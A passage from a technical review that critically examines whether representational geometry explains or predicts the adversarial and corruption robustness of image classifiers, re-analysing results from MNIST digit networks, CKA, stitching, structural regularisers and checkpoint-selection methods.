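Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $y$ is the correct class of image $x$, $\delta$ is the change to the image, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. Computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical, so training uses an attack to approximate it.

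### Forty-eight digit networks

Ismalej and colleagues trained 48 copies of their small digit network on 1,000 MNIST images. Three copies saw only clean images. The other 45 covered three attacks, five budgets and three random seeds. Each attack computes the gradient $g$, which gives the direction in which changing the pixels raises the loss fastest, and then takes a single step:

| Attack | Step | Effect |
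|---|---|---|
| FGSM (fast gradient sign method) | $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ | moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ |
| $\ell_2$ | $\varepsilon\,g/\lVert g\rVert_2$ | gives the whole change a length of $\varepsilon$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\varepsilon\,g/\lVert g\rVert_\infty$ | moves the most sensitive pixel by $\varepsilon$ and the others by less |

The highest budgets were 32/255 for FGSM and $\ell_\infty$, and 2.0 for $\ell_2$. At these budgets, against the attack they had trained on, the $\ell_\infty$-trained networks lost 17.3 percentage points of accuracy, the FGSM-trained networks lost 32.6, and the $\ell_2$-trained networks lost 39.8. By this standard test, $\ell_\infty$ training gives the best defence.

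The measures of representational stability gave the opposite ranking. Averaged over all three attacks, the $\ell_\infty$-trained networks had the largest normalized displacement of the three defences, at 0.233. They also had the lowest neighbour recovery, with only 30% of attacked images keeping their clean original among their ten nearest neighbours. The FGSM-trained networks did best on both measures. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that robust accuracy and representational stability can rank the same defences in opposite orders.

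### Where the reversal comes from

The two rankings use different tests. The accuracy ranking gives each network its own attack, while the displacement ranking averages over the same three attacks for every network. At the highest budget, the reversal disappears when both measures use the same attack:

| Attack | Measure | $\ell_\infty$-trained | FGSM-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each network's own | Accuracy lost | 0.173 | 0.326 |
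| Each network's own | Displacement | 0.133 | 0.206 |
| FGSM for both | Accuracy lost | 0.721 | 0.326 |
| FGSM for both | Displacement | 0.300 | 0.206 |

On their own attacks, the $\ell_\infty$-trained networks do better on both measures. Under FGSM, they do worse on both.

The rest of the appendix confirms this agreement. From the middle budget (8/255) upwards, the $\ell_\infty$-trained networks lose the most accuracy of the three defences under every one of the attacks. At the highest budget, the average loss over the three attacks is 0.299 for FGSM training, 0.316 for $\ell_2$ and 0.520 for $\ell_\infty$, the same order as for displacement. (The FGSM-trained networks lose slightly less than the $\ell_2$-trained ones partly because they start lower, with a clean accuracy of 85.9% compared with 89.7%. Their average accuracy under attack is also lower, at 56% compared with 58%.)

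The $\ell_\infty$-trained networks looked best because their own attack was the weakest. At the same nominal limit of 8/255, FGSM lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 23.2 points, while the $\ell_\infty$ attack lowered it by 5.5. FGSM changes every pixel by the full 8/255. The $\ell_\infty$ attack changes only the pixel with the largest gradient by that much, so its perturbations were only about a quarter as long.

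The $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks also push an image in exactly the same direction, apart from the clipping that keeps pixels within the valid range. The only other difference is the length of the step, which for $\ell_\infty$ is about 43% of the $\ell_2$ length at each of the five budgets. $\ell_\infty$ training is therefore close to $\ell_2$ training with a smaller budget. If so, a network's loss on its own attack should depend on the length of the step and not on the attack's name. The measurements bear this out:

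| Attack and budget | Average length of the change | Accuracy lost by networks trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.16 | 0.044 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.046 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 16/255 | 0.32 | 0.089 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.112 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 32/255 | 0.64 | 0.173 |
| $\ell_2$, 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.220 |
| $\ell_2$, 2.0 | 1.50 | 0.398 |

The three smaller settings follow the same order. A defence can therefore gain an advantage in this kind of comparison just by training on a weaker attack.

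Ismalej and colleagues recognise that attacks with equal nominal budgets were harder on some networks than on others. They present geometry as a remedy because it lets them compare every network under every attack. But accuracy allows the same comparison, which they make in their appendix. They also suggest matching attacks by the size of the change each one actually makes, which would address the problem directly.

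Their claim holds only in that the two measures improve by different amounts. Under the strongest FGSM attack, $\ell_\infty$ training reduced the loss of accuracy by 16% and displacement by 28%, compared with no defence. FGSM training reduced the loss of accuracy by 62% and displacement by 50%. We wouldn't expect these reductions to be proportional, because accuracy changes only when a point crosses a decision boundary. The undefended networks classified only 3.8% of these images correctly, so many points could move a quarter less and still end up on the wrong side.

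### The same networks in 64 dimensions

The displacement and recovery figures above come from the three-dimensional M-PHATE embedding, which exaggerates the damage. Under FGSM at 16/255, neighbour recovery in the undefended networks was 87% in the original 64 dimensions but 25% in the embedding. The FGSM-trained networks reached 99% in the original dimensions, so at this perturbation size, recovery in 64 dimensions barely distinguishes a defended network from an undefended one that has lost 60 points of accuracy.

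The embedding also changes one of the rankings. Under the $\ell_2$ attack at the highest budget, the results for maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) were:

| Training | Accuracy lost | Squared MMD, 3 dimensions | Squared MMD, 64 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 0.801 | 0.0206 | 0.0152 |
| FGSM | 0.470 | 0.0076 | 0.0089 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.398 | 0.0076 | 0.0072 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.666 | 0.0140 | 0.0065 |

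In three dimensions, the $\ell_\infty$-trained networks have the largest shift of the three defences, which matches their loss of accuracy. In 64 dimensions they have the smallest shift, so the structural measure disagrees with accuracy and is misleading here. This is probably because MMD ignores the pairing between clean and attacked points and can therefore miss images of 4s and 9s that swap places. Under FGSM, the 64-dimensional MMD ranks all four kinds of training in the same order as accuracy.

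The study is small, and its single-step attacks give only a loose upper bound on robust accuracy. But in the three-dimensional embedding, none of the 45 combinations of defence, attack and budget produced a larger displacement than the undefended networks had. Adversarial training made both the networks more robust and their representations steadier.

### Robust and ordinary networks compared

Earlier work had found the same steadiness in larger networks. *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) used CKA to compare the representations of clean and attacked images, layer by layer. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps up the loss gradient and brings the image back within the perturbation budget whenever a step exceeds it. In ordinary networks, the representations hardly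 changed in the early layers (in some cases, up to the first third of the network), but CKA fell almost to zero by the last layer. In adversarially trained networks, CKA stayed high in all layers.

The robust CIFAR-10 network in the study classified 87.6% of clean test images correctly but only 44.2% of attacked ones, even though Cianfarani and colleagues describe the clean and attacked representations of robust networks as indistinguishable by similarity measures. CKA can stay high while accuracy falls because it is insensitive to small shifts in the representation, and a small shift can move a point across a decision boundary. The usual worry is the reverse, that accuracy will stay high while the structure degrades.

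Cianfarani and colleagues also compared layers. In ordinary networks, neighbouring layers formed blocks with similar representations, but in robust networks these blocks disappeared and even distant layers resembled each other. They found similar results with other similarity measures and interpret the pattern as a lack of specialisation. This interpretation is still uncertain because Davari and colleagues could change a table of CKA values between layers almost arbitrarily without changing accuracy.

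**Neural collapse under attack.** In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su and colleagues studied neural collapse in ordinary and adversarially trained networks. According to the summary of their findings in *CÆNL* (Alqithami, 2026), small attacks can disrupt the tight, evenly spaced classes of ordinary networks, while in robust networks the clean and attacked images have aligned arrangements. A tidy arrangement of clean images therefore doesn't indicate that the arrangement will survive an attack.

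**Stitching.** Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, avoided similarity scores altogether. They took the first layers of one trained network $f$ and the last layers of another, $g$, and connected them with a simple affine map $T$:

$$g_{>j}\circ T\circ f_{\le i}$$

Only $T$ was trained, and both networks stayed frozen. If the combined network works, the last layers of $g$ can use the representations of $f$. This tests function directly, and it can test more than one function because the combined network's clean and robust accuracy can both be measured.

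Balogh and Jelasity found that robust and ordinary CIFAR-10 networks fitted together at every layer when judged by clean accuracy, but not when judged by robust accuracy, measured with AutoAttack. A combined network with an ordinary front part lost all its robustness once that part extended beyond the first few layers. When the front part was robust and the end was ordinary, robustness survived only if the join was close to the output. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the classes have already formed clusters near the output in both kinds of network, which makes the layers there easy to match.

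If the last layers of an ordinary network work well when placed in a robust one, most of the robustness must come from how the earlier layers respond to changes in the pixels. Clusters of clean images in the penultimate layer can look much the same whether or not the network is robust.

Balogh and Jelasity also stitched robust networks to themselves with a single affine map. The two halves already matched perfectly, so the map was not needed to align them. Training the map for clean accuracy made the network more accurate on clean images but much less robust at most layers. When they trained the map on attacked images instead, they could stitch two different robust networks together and keep both accuracy and robustness.

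*Explaining the Role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes an explanation for how adversarial training affects different kinds of network. It builds on the conjecture that natural data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the surrounding space. Training on attacked examples that lie off this surface improves robustness, while training on those that lie on it improves accuracy on new data. Vision models have low-dimensional early layers, so attacks on them tend to produce off-surface examples. This would explain why adversarial training makes vision models more robust but less accurate on new images.

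### Rewarding compact classes

If robust networks have steadier representations, we might hope to get robustness by training for good structure directly. The simplest version rewards tight, well-separated classes. Todescato and Carbonera (2026), in *Silhouette Loss*, turned the silhouette into a training term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sil}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\frac{b_i-a_i}{\tilde m(a_i,b_i)+\epsilon}$$

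The sum covers the $B$ images in a training batch. For each image, $a_i$ is the cosine distance to its own class and $b_i$ is the cosine distance to the nearest other class. The ordinary silhouette uses a minimum and a maximum, which are awkward for gradient descent, so $b_i$ and $\tilde m$ use smooth approximations instead. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Average accuracy over seven image datasets rose from 36.7% with the standard cross-entropy loss to 39.1% with both the silhouette term and contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in pairs. Contrastive training without the silhouette term gave 37.9%. Adding only the silhouette term to cross-entropy raised accuracy from 19.6% to 26.6% on a flower dataset, but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 (83.91% to 83.93%) and slightly lowered accuracy on an aircraft dataset.

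Todescato and Carbonera did not attack their networks, so these results cover only clean accuracy. A high silhouette score after this training would be weak evidence of any other property, because the network was trained to produce one.

Alqithami tested a similar idea under attack. The training term penalises the ratio of within-class to between-class spread when it exceeds a set target. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with 60% of the labels, the full method raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.7 points, to 73.4%. In separate classification experiments, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was close to zero.

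Networks without adversarial training usually score about zero at this budget, so the test can't rule out a small improvement. A weaker budget, at which ordinary networks still get some images right, would be more informative. But Alqithami also constructs a counterexample to show that clean geometry alone can't guarantee robustness to changes in the input. The training term depends on where the network maps clean images, and it doesn't limit how far a small pixel change can move their representations.

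### Preserving distances

Beshkov, Verhellen and Lepperød (2025), in *Isometric representations in neural networks improve robustness*, tried to impose such a limit. They asked the network to keep the distances between images of the same class as they were in the input:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \beta\,\frac{1}{N^2}\left\lVert G\odot D_{\mathrm{in}} - G\odot D_{\mathrm{out}}\right\rVert_F^2$$

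$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss. $D_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $D_{\mathrm{out}}$ contain the distances between all pairs of $N$ images before and after the network's layers. The matrix $G$ is 1 for pairs from the same class and 0 for others, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so pairs from different classes are ignored and the network can still push the classes apart.

The argument for robustness is that a map that preserves distances has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so a small change to the input moves the representation no further than it moves the input. This would be guaranteed if the map preserved distances between every pair of inputs, but the training term covers only pairs of training images from the same class, not pairs of an image and its attacked version. The guarantee is also most likely to fail near decision boundaries, which an attack must cross to change the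 predicted class. In a toy example by Beshkov and colleagues, the map stopped preserving distances around these boundaries, and the network's response to small changes was greatest there.

They tested the networks with FGSM and report a clear improvement on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as $\beta$ rose, shown as curves without a table of robust accuracies. They add that the MNIST result is not competitive with the best defences. The cost in clean accuracy was:

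| $\beta$ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.6% | 97.1% | 96.8% | 97.0% | 96.9% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.8% | 85.9% | 86.8% | 85.5% | 79.3% | 25.4% |

A moderate $\beta$ does not reduce clean accuracy, but at the strongest setting the CIFAR-10 network misclassifies three in four clean images. Its accuracy is then so low that a small drop under attack would not mean the network is robust.

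The attack may also have weakened as $\beta$ rose. In the paper's equations, FGSM follows the gradient of the whole training loss, including the distance term. If the experiments did the same, then at a high $\beta$ the attack was partly optimized to distort distances within classes rather than to cause a wrong answer. A fair test would use an attack optimized only to cause misclassification. Testing other kinds of attack is even more important because Beshkov and colleagues expect their term to weaken gradient-based ones.

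*Adversarial Robustness with Partial Isometry* (2024), which proposes a related defence, also reports tests with PGD and AutoAttack.

### How a weak attack can flatter a defence

An attack that fails may mean that no harmful change exists, or that the attack looked in the wrong place. Suppose an attacker can change one number, $t$, from 0 to anything between -1 and 1, and the right class leads the other class by

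$$1 - t + 3t^3.$$

At $t = 0$ the lead is 1, and it initially shrinks as $t$ increases, so FGSM jumps to $t = 1$. The lead there is 3, so the image counts as robust. An attack with many small steps stops at $t = 1/3$, where the lead is lowest for positive $t$ but still 0.78. However, at $t = -1$ the lead is $-1$, so the network is wrong. An attack that also starts from a point below $-1/3$ would find this error.

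A defence can improve accuracy under FGSM without making the network safer, by changing the shape of the loss so that the gradient at the clean image points away from the nearest error. Any new training term changes the shape of the loss, so a gain under FGSM alone is weak evidence that the term makes the network more robust.

Real defences show how large the effect can be. Mi, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Topology-preserving Adversarial Training for Alleviating Natural Accuracy Degradation*, compare a number of adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10, including these:

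| Method | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.2% | 55.1% | 51.7% |
| TRADES | 85.7% | 56.1% | 53.4% |
| GAIRAT | 86.3% | 59.5% | 40.3% |

TRADES adds an adjustable weight on robustness, and GAIRAT gives some training images more weight than others. GAIRAT is the best method in the comparison under 20-step PGD, a much stronger attack than FGSM, but the worst under AutoAttack, where it scores 13 points below TRADES.

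Every method here faces the same attack, but the attack is less effective at exposing errors in some methods than in others. Only stronger and more varied attacks solve this problem. The digit experiments had a different problem, because each network faced an attack of a different size, and matching the size of the changes solves it.

### Keeping an ordinary network's neighbours

Mi and colleagues based their method, TRAIN, on the observation that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. They suspected that it does so by changing which images are neighbours. To check, they trained networks on CIFAR-100 with TRADES, increasing the weight on robustness from 1 to 6, and classified each test image by a vote among its nearest training images in the penultimate layer. The vote became less accurate as the weight rose. Training harder for robustness therefore worsened this measure of structure,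 although adversarial training improved displacement in the digit networks.

TRAIN trains an ordinary network alongside the robust one and encourages the robust network to copy its neighbours. For two clean images $i$ and $j$, the method computes how likely $i$ is to be a neighbour of $j$:

$$p_{i|j} = \frac{2-\tilde d_{ij}}{\sum_{k\ne j}\left(2-\tilde d_{jk}\right)}$$

Here $\tilde d_{ij}$ is the cosine distance between the two representations, minus the distance from $j$ to its nearest neighbour. The robust network has its own probabilities $q_{i|j}$, and the training term measures how far they are from those of the ordinary network:

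$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}} + \lambda\sum_{i,j}\left[p_{i|j}\log\frac{p_{i|j}}{q_{i|j}} + (1-p_{i|j})\log\frac{1-p_{i|j}}{1-q_{i|j}}\right]$$

This term changes only the robust network. When Mi and colleagues let it change the ordinary network as well, much of the gain in clean accuracy disappeared.

The largest improvement came from adding the term to TRADES on CIFAR-100, with a budget of about 8/255:

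| Method | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack divided by clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 58.6% | 28.7% | 25.9% | 0.44 |
| TRADES with TRAIN | 67.5% | 35.0% | 29.0% | 0.43 |

The headline gain of 6.3 points in robust accuracy was measured under PGD, and the gain under AutoAttack is 3.0 points. The PGD gain also depends on the baseline, which Mi and colleagues took from another paper. In a separate illustration, they show a TRADES network that scores 30.93% under PGD and a TRAIN network that scores 33.97%, a gain of 3.0 points.

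The last column suggests that the AutoAttack gain comes from higher clean accuracy. An image can count as robust only if the network also classifies its clean version correctly, so the ratio is the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack. That share was about the same with and without TRAIN. On CIFAR-10 it was about 0.62 without the term and 0.63 with it. TRAIN seems to be a good way to recover clean accuracy, which is what Mi and colleagues designed it for, but there is little sign that preserving neighbours makes any given answer harder to overturn.

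They also compared TRAIN with other terms that shape the representations, this time starting from plain adversarial training on CIFAR-100:

| Added term | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 24.8% |
| Pull images of the same class together (MCA) | 57.2% | 25.8% |
| Copy exact distances from an ordinary network (RKD) | 64.0% | 24.9% |
| Copy neighbour probabilities (TRAIN) | 66.4% | 25.8% |

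Pulling classes together and copying neighbours each raised robust accuracy one point above the baseline, but they had opposite effects on clean accuracy. Copying exact distances raised clean accuracy and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. If a particular kind of structure caused the robustness, we would expect clearer differences between these terms.

### Similar units side by side

Structure can also concern the units of a layer instead of its classes. Neurons that lie close together in the brain often respond to similar things, and topographic regularization imitates this. Truong and Hasson (2026), in *Beyond topography*, arranged the units of the penultimate layer on a square grid and added a term to the loss:

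$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{spatial}}$$

The experiments used two versions of the spatial term. Weight similarity penalises the straight-line distance between the incoming weights of neighbouring units. Activation similarity penalises $1-r$, where $r$ is the correlation between neighbouring units' activations over a batch of images.

The paper's largest experiment used ResNet34s fine-tuned on 100 ImageNet classes, with five networks for each setting. Clean accuracy was about 89% in every setting, so it doesn't explain the differences in robustness. The topographic networks generally lost less accuracy than the controls when images had white noise, pink noise (which is strongest at coarse scales) or a disc covering the centre. With salt-and-pepper noise, the controls did best at four of the five severities.

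Truong and Hasson also report better resistance to FGSM and to fooling images, which an attacker builds from scratch to make the network confident in a chosen class. The FGSM test used 100 images, each the closest to the centre of its class. Neither test is a substitute for AutoAttack, and images near a class's centre may be unusually easy to defend.

The two versions lowered the participation ratio by very different amounts. It was about 53 in the control networks, 38 or 21 with weight similarity, depending on $\lambda$, and about 1 with activation similarity, which means nearly all the variance lay in a single direction. That direction mostly reflected the overall size of the activations. When every representation was scaled to the same length, the ratio for activation similarity was 44 to 49, close to that of the controls. Both versions improved robustness to several kinds of noise, so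 neither a low nor a high participation ratio can explain the improvement.

Truong and Hasson also added random noise to the readout weights. Only weight similarity helped consistently against this noise. On MNIST, networks trained with weight similarity lost up to about 5% of their accuracy, while those trained with activation similarity lost up to 20%.

The scale of the weights may explain part of this. Shrinking all the weight vectors brings them closer together, but it also shrinks the activations. The readout can compensate with larger weights, which makes noise of a fixed size matter less, as in the one-unit network described earlier. Shrinking the activations would not change their similarity, because correlation does not depend on scale. Adding noise in proportion to the size of the readout weights would show how much of the advantage remains.

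### Why a joint gain does not establish a cause

Even if a new training term improves both a structural score and robust accuracy, and the robustness holds up under AutoAttack, the improved structure could be a by-product rather than the cause of the robustness. A term that makes the network respond less to small changes in the pixels will improve robust accuracy. The weaker response will also reduce displacement, keeping attacked images near their originals. Structure and robustness are partly linked by definition, because displacement under attack measures how strongly the network responds.

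One way to test whether representational structure causes robustness is to change the structure and hold everything else fixed. Adding the nuisance units described earlier, which the readout ignores, to the penultimate layer of an adversarially trained network can raise displacement and make the classes less distinct without changing any prediction. Robustness therefore does not require stable representations across the whole layer. Only the parts that the readout uses can affect robustness, and a score that weights all units equally does not distinguish them from the rest.

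This leaves open whether training with a structural term is useful. Researchers need a control that constrains the network to a similar degree without imposing the structure. For weight similarity, the control could be an ordinary penalty on the size of the same weights. For the isometry term, it could be a direct penalty on the network's sensitivity to its input, tuned to give the same clean accuracy. The case for a causal role would be much stronger if the structural term still gave higher accuracy under strong attacks than the control, and if, among networks trained with that term, those with more of the intended structure gained more.

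## Whether structure predicts failure across many models

A structural score can predict robustness without causing it. If a score computed on ordinary images showed which networks would later fail, engineers could use it to choose between networks before knowing what conditions the networks would face. To be worth computing, the score has to predict failure better than clean accuracy, which engineers usually know already.

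### Clean clusters and corrupted images

Ho, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models*, compared twelve ImageNet classifiers: ten convolutional networks and two vision transformers. They ran k-means on each network's penultimate representations of clean test images and computed the purity of the clusters. They then compared two ratios:

$$\text{indicator} = \frac{\text{purity on clean images}}{\text{clean accuracy}} \qquad \text{robustness} = \frac{\text{accuracy on corrupted images}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

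The corrupted images came from ImageNet-C, with nineteen corruptions at five severities. AlexNet had an indicator of 0.33 and kept 36% of its accuracy. DeiT-small, a vision transformer, had an indicator of 0.87 and kept 71%.

Across the twelve networks, a linear fit on the indicator accounted for 83% of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.83$). Multiplying the purity by that of a second clustering method raised $R^2$ to 0.87. A simpler measure, the overlap between within-class and between-class distances, reached only 0.27. It was a weak baseline because it is a difference between raw distances, so it depends on the overall size of each network's activations.

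Ho and colleagues did not report the most important baseline, which is how well clean accuracy alone predicts robustness. Their published figures yield an $R^2$ of 0.71 for this baseline, so most of the indicator's success could come from more accurate networks having both purer clusters and greater robustness. The indicator does seem to add something, because its correlation with robustness is still 0.64 when clean accuracy is held constant, but twelve networks are too few for a precise estimate.

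Networks with similar clean accuracy show how much the clusters add:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Purity | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A-Mobile | 74.1% | 45.3% | 42.4% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.6% | 52.1% | 41.1% |
| DeiT-tiny | 74.5% | 60.0% | 47.0% |
| PolyNet | 81.0% | 69.7% | 48.3% |
| DeiT-small | 81.2% | 70.8% | 57.9% |

Purity correctly ranks DeiT-tiny first among the first three networks, but it puts the other two in the wrong order. It also barely reflects the gap of nearly ten points between PolyNet and DeiT-small.

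The combined indicator predicted robustness to attacks less well. Its highest $R^2$ was 0.66 for DeepFool, which looks for a small change that moves an input across a decision boundary, and 0.44 for the single-step attack FGSM.

### A graph for each class

*Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hazratian and Zia, 2026) describes *TorRicc*, a method that uses graphs instead of clusters to choose among checkpoints, the copies of a network that engineers save during training. For each checkpoint, the analyst scales the representation of each ordinary image to length 1 and builds one graph per class. An edge joins two images if each is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours, and closer pairs get heavier edges.

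The method then computes two quantities for each graph. The one that Hazratian and Zia call torsion comes from the graph's normalized Laplacian:

$$L = I - D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}, \qquad \tau = \sum_{\lambda_i > 0}\log\lambda_i$$

$W$ contains the edge weights, $D$ contains the total weight at each point, and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $L$. A chain of three points with edges of weight 1 has eigenvalues 0, 1 and 2, so its torsion is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Joining the two ends makes a triangle with eigenvalues 0, 1.5 and 1.5, and the torsion rises to 0.81. Hazratian and Zia interpret high torsion as a sign of a tangled class, with many alternative routes between its points.

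Ollivier–Ricci curvature describes how much the neighbourhoods of two joined points overlap:

$$\kappa(u,v) = 1 - \frac{W_1(\mu_u,\mu_v)}{d(u,v)}$$

The distribution $\mu_u$ spreads one unit of mass over the neighbours of $u$ in proportion to the edge weights. $W_1$ is the least total distance the mass must travel to turn $\mu_u$ into $\mu_v$, and $d(u,v)$ is the distance between $u$ and $v$ along the graph. Each edge of the triangle has curvature 0.5. An edge that is the only link between two larger groups usually has negative curvature.

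After averaging both quantities over the classes, the method standardises them across the checkpoints of one training run and combines them into a ranking score:

$$\text{GeoScore} = z_\tau - z_\kappa$$

The checkpoint with the lowest score should be the most robust. Hazratian and Zia call the method label-free, but this applies only to the shifted images, because building the graphs requires class labels for the ordinary images.

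They tested it mainly on checkpoints of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The rank correlations with accuracy on shifted images were:

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Anisotropy (how unevenly the representations spread over directions) | +0.93 |
| Feature norm (the length of the representations) | -0.91 |
| Torsion | -0.88 |
| Heat trace (another summary of the Laplacian's eigenvalues) | +0.84 |
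| Total length of the $H_0$ bars | -0.70 |
| Curvature | +0.68 |
| CKA | +0.11 |

Torsion is a good predictor here, but two much simpler measures do slightly better. This undermines Hazratian and Zia's claim that their measures capture structure that norms miss.

### What a single training run can show

Checkpoints from one run are not independent networks. Accuracy on shifted images tends to rise during training, so almost any quantity that rises or falls steadily over the same period could correlate strongly with it, even the number of completed epochs (passes through the training data). Hazratian and Zia do not report correlations that control for training time or clean accuracy, so the high values in the table are weak evidence that geometry adds information.

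Their test of checkpoint selection illustrates the problem:

| Rule for choosing a checkpoint | Epoch chosen | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible choice | 199 | 89.75% |
| Lowest torsion | 199 | 89.75% |
| Lowest GeoScore | 160 | 86.25% |
| Highest curvature | 60 | 71.25% |

Torsion identified the best checkpoint, but always taking the last checkpoint would have done so too. GeoScore, which is meant to improve on torsion by adding curvature, did worse than taking the last checkpoint.

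A second test used corrupted images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The best checkpoint came from epoch 40, while selecting by torsion gave epoch 20 and selecting by GeoScore gave epoch 60. All three had accuracies of about 32 to 33%. Hazratian and Zia state that they used the same checkpoints in both tests and computed the measures only from ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Each measure should therefore select the same checkpoint in both tests, but torsion gave epoch 199 in the earlier test and epoch 20 in this one.

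Some of the torsion values are also impossible under the stated definition. With ten neighbours per image, the reported torsion is 499, but it could be at most about 210. No eigenvalue of a normalized Laplacian exceeds 2, so each adds at most 0.69 to the torsion, and the heat trace reported for the same graphs implies that they had at most about 300 points. The code may therefore have computed something other than the published formula.

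As controls, Hazratian and Zia shuffled the class labels, shuffled the features, and rewired the graphs while keeping each point's number of edges. In each case, the correlations between their measures and accuracy disappeared or changed sign. Rotating the representations, which preserves distances, left the correlations largely intact. The measures therefore depend on which images are neighbours, not just on the number of edges.

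These controls do not rule out training time as the explanation. If neighbourhoods within classes change steadily during training, torsion will track training time, and shuffling will destroy that relation too. A better control would compare many separate runs at the same epoch, with similar clean accuracy.

### Geometry and new classes

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) compared how well the representations of separately trained networks transfer to new classes. They froze each network, trained a linear probe on images of the new classes, and used the probe's accuracy to measure transfer.

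Their markers come from a theory of how easily a flat boundary can separate classes. Suppose we project the representations onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions. Classes that are compact and far apart usually remain separable even after losing many dimensions. The critical number of neurons, $N_{\text{crit}}$, is the smallest number of dimensions at which the classes remain separable at least half the time:

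$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,(1+R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})}$$

$P$ is the number of classes, and the other three quantities describe their shape:

- **Effective dimension**, $D_{\text{eff}}$, is roughly the number of directions in which the points of a class vary.
- **Effective radius**, $R_{\text{eff}}$, is the size of that variation relative to the distance of the class's centre from the origin.
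- **Effective utility**, $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a class becomes more compressed without becoming easier to separate. It approaches 0 as classes collapse to points.

Unlike the participation ratio, these quantities give more weight to the points that matter most for placing a boundary.

For two classes with a dimension of 10, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9, $N_{\text{crit}}$ is 11.1. Reducing the dimension to 8 lowers it to 8.9, so the classes become easier to separate. But Chou and colleagues found that a low dimension is a bad sign when a network is applied to new classes. They suggest that networks with a low dimension have become too specialised, keeping only the few features that distinguish the classes they were trained on.

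They trained several architectures on CIFAR-10, including ResNets and VGGs. For each architecture and each of two optimisers, they trained 48 networks, one for each combination of four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. Every network had a training accuracy above 99% and a test accuracy between 88% and 95%. The new classes came from CIFAR-100 and from ImageNet photographs shrunk to the size of CIFAR images.

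Clean accuracy correlated only weakly and inconsistently with transfer. Effective dimension, utility and the ordinary participation ratio predicted transfer much better across architectures and optimisers. NC1, the measure of neural collapse, was less consistent. The narrow range of clean accuracy limited how well it could predict transfer, but the comparison is still useful because engineers often choose between networks with similar accuracy.

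The rule applies only to networks that have already learned the task. Chou and colleagues note that untrained networks have very high-dimensional classes and generalise poorly.

Across a wider range of networks, dimension may partly reflect ordinary accuracy. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) measured the participation ratio of the final representations in 52 ImageNet classifiers, whose accuracies ranged from 58% to 86%. The ratio had a correlation of 0.67 with ImageNet accuracy after controlling for the number of parameters. Differences in accuracy don't explain the results of Chou and colleagues, whose networks were similarly accurate, but studies of more varied networks need to control for accuracy.

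### Twenty pairs of published networks

Chou and colleagues then tested their markers on 20 architectures for which the PyTorch library offers two sets of trained weights, v1 and v2. In every pair, v2 has the higher ImageNet accuracy. They predicted that one version would transfer better if its effective dimension and utility were both higher, each by more than the sum of the two standard errors, and otherwise made no prediction. They checked the predictions with linear probes on nine datasets, including images of flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

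They report that the markers were right in 73% of comparisons and ImageNet accuracy in 37%, but these percentages apparently cover different sets of comparisons. The text describes predictions for 15 pairs, while the detailed results list 14, with v1 favoured in 13 and v2 in one. Fourteen pairs and nine datasets give 126 comparisons, of which the markers got 92 (73%) right. The 37% matches 67 out of 180, which would cover all 20 pairs. On the markers' 126 comparisons, ImageNet accuracy was right 40 times (32%), so the markers' advantage is slightly larger than reported.

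However, always choosing v1 would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The markers' advantage over this rule comes entirely from one architecture, a Wide ResNet, where they correctly favoured v2 on eight of nine datasets.

The pairs without a prediction provide some further support for the markers. If the 37% does cover all 20 pairs, then v2 did better in 27 of the 54 comparisons where the markers gave no prediction, but in only 32 of the 117 where they predicted that v1 would do better. The comparisons without a prediction therefore seem to be ones where neither version had a clear advantage.

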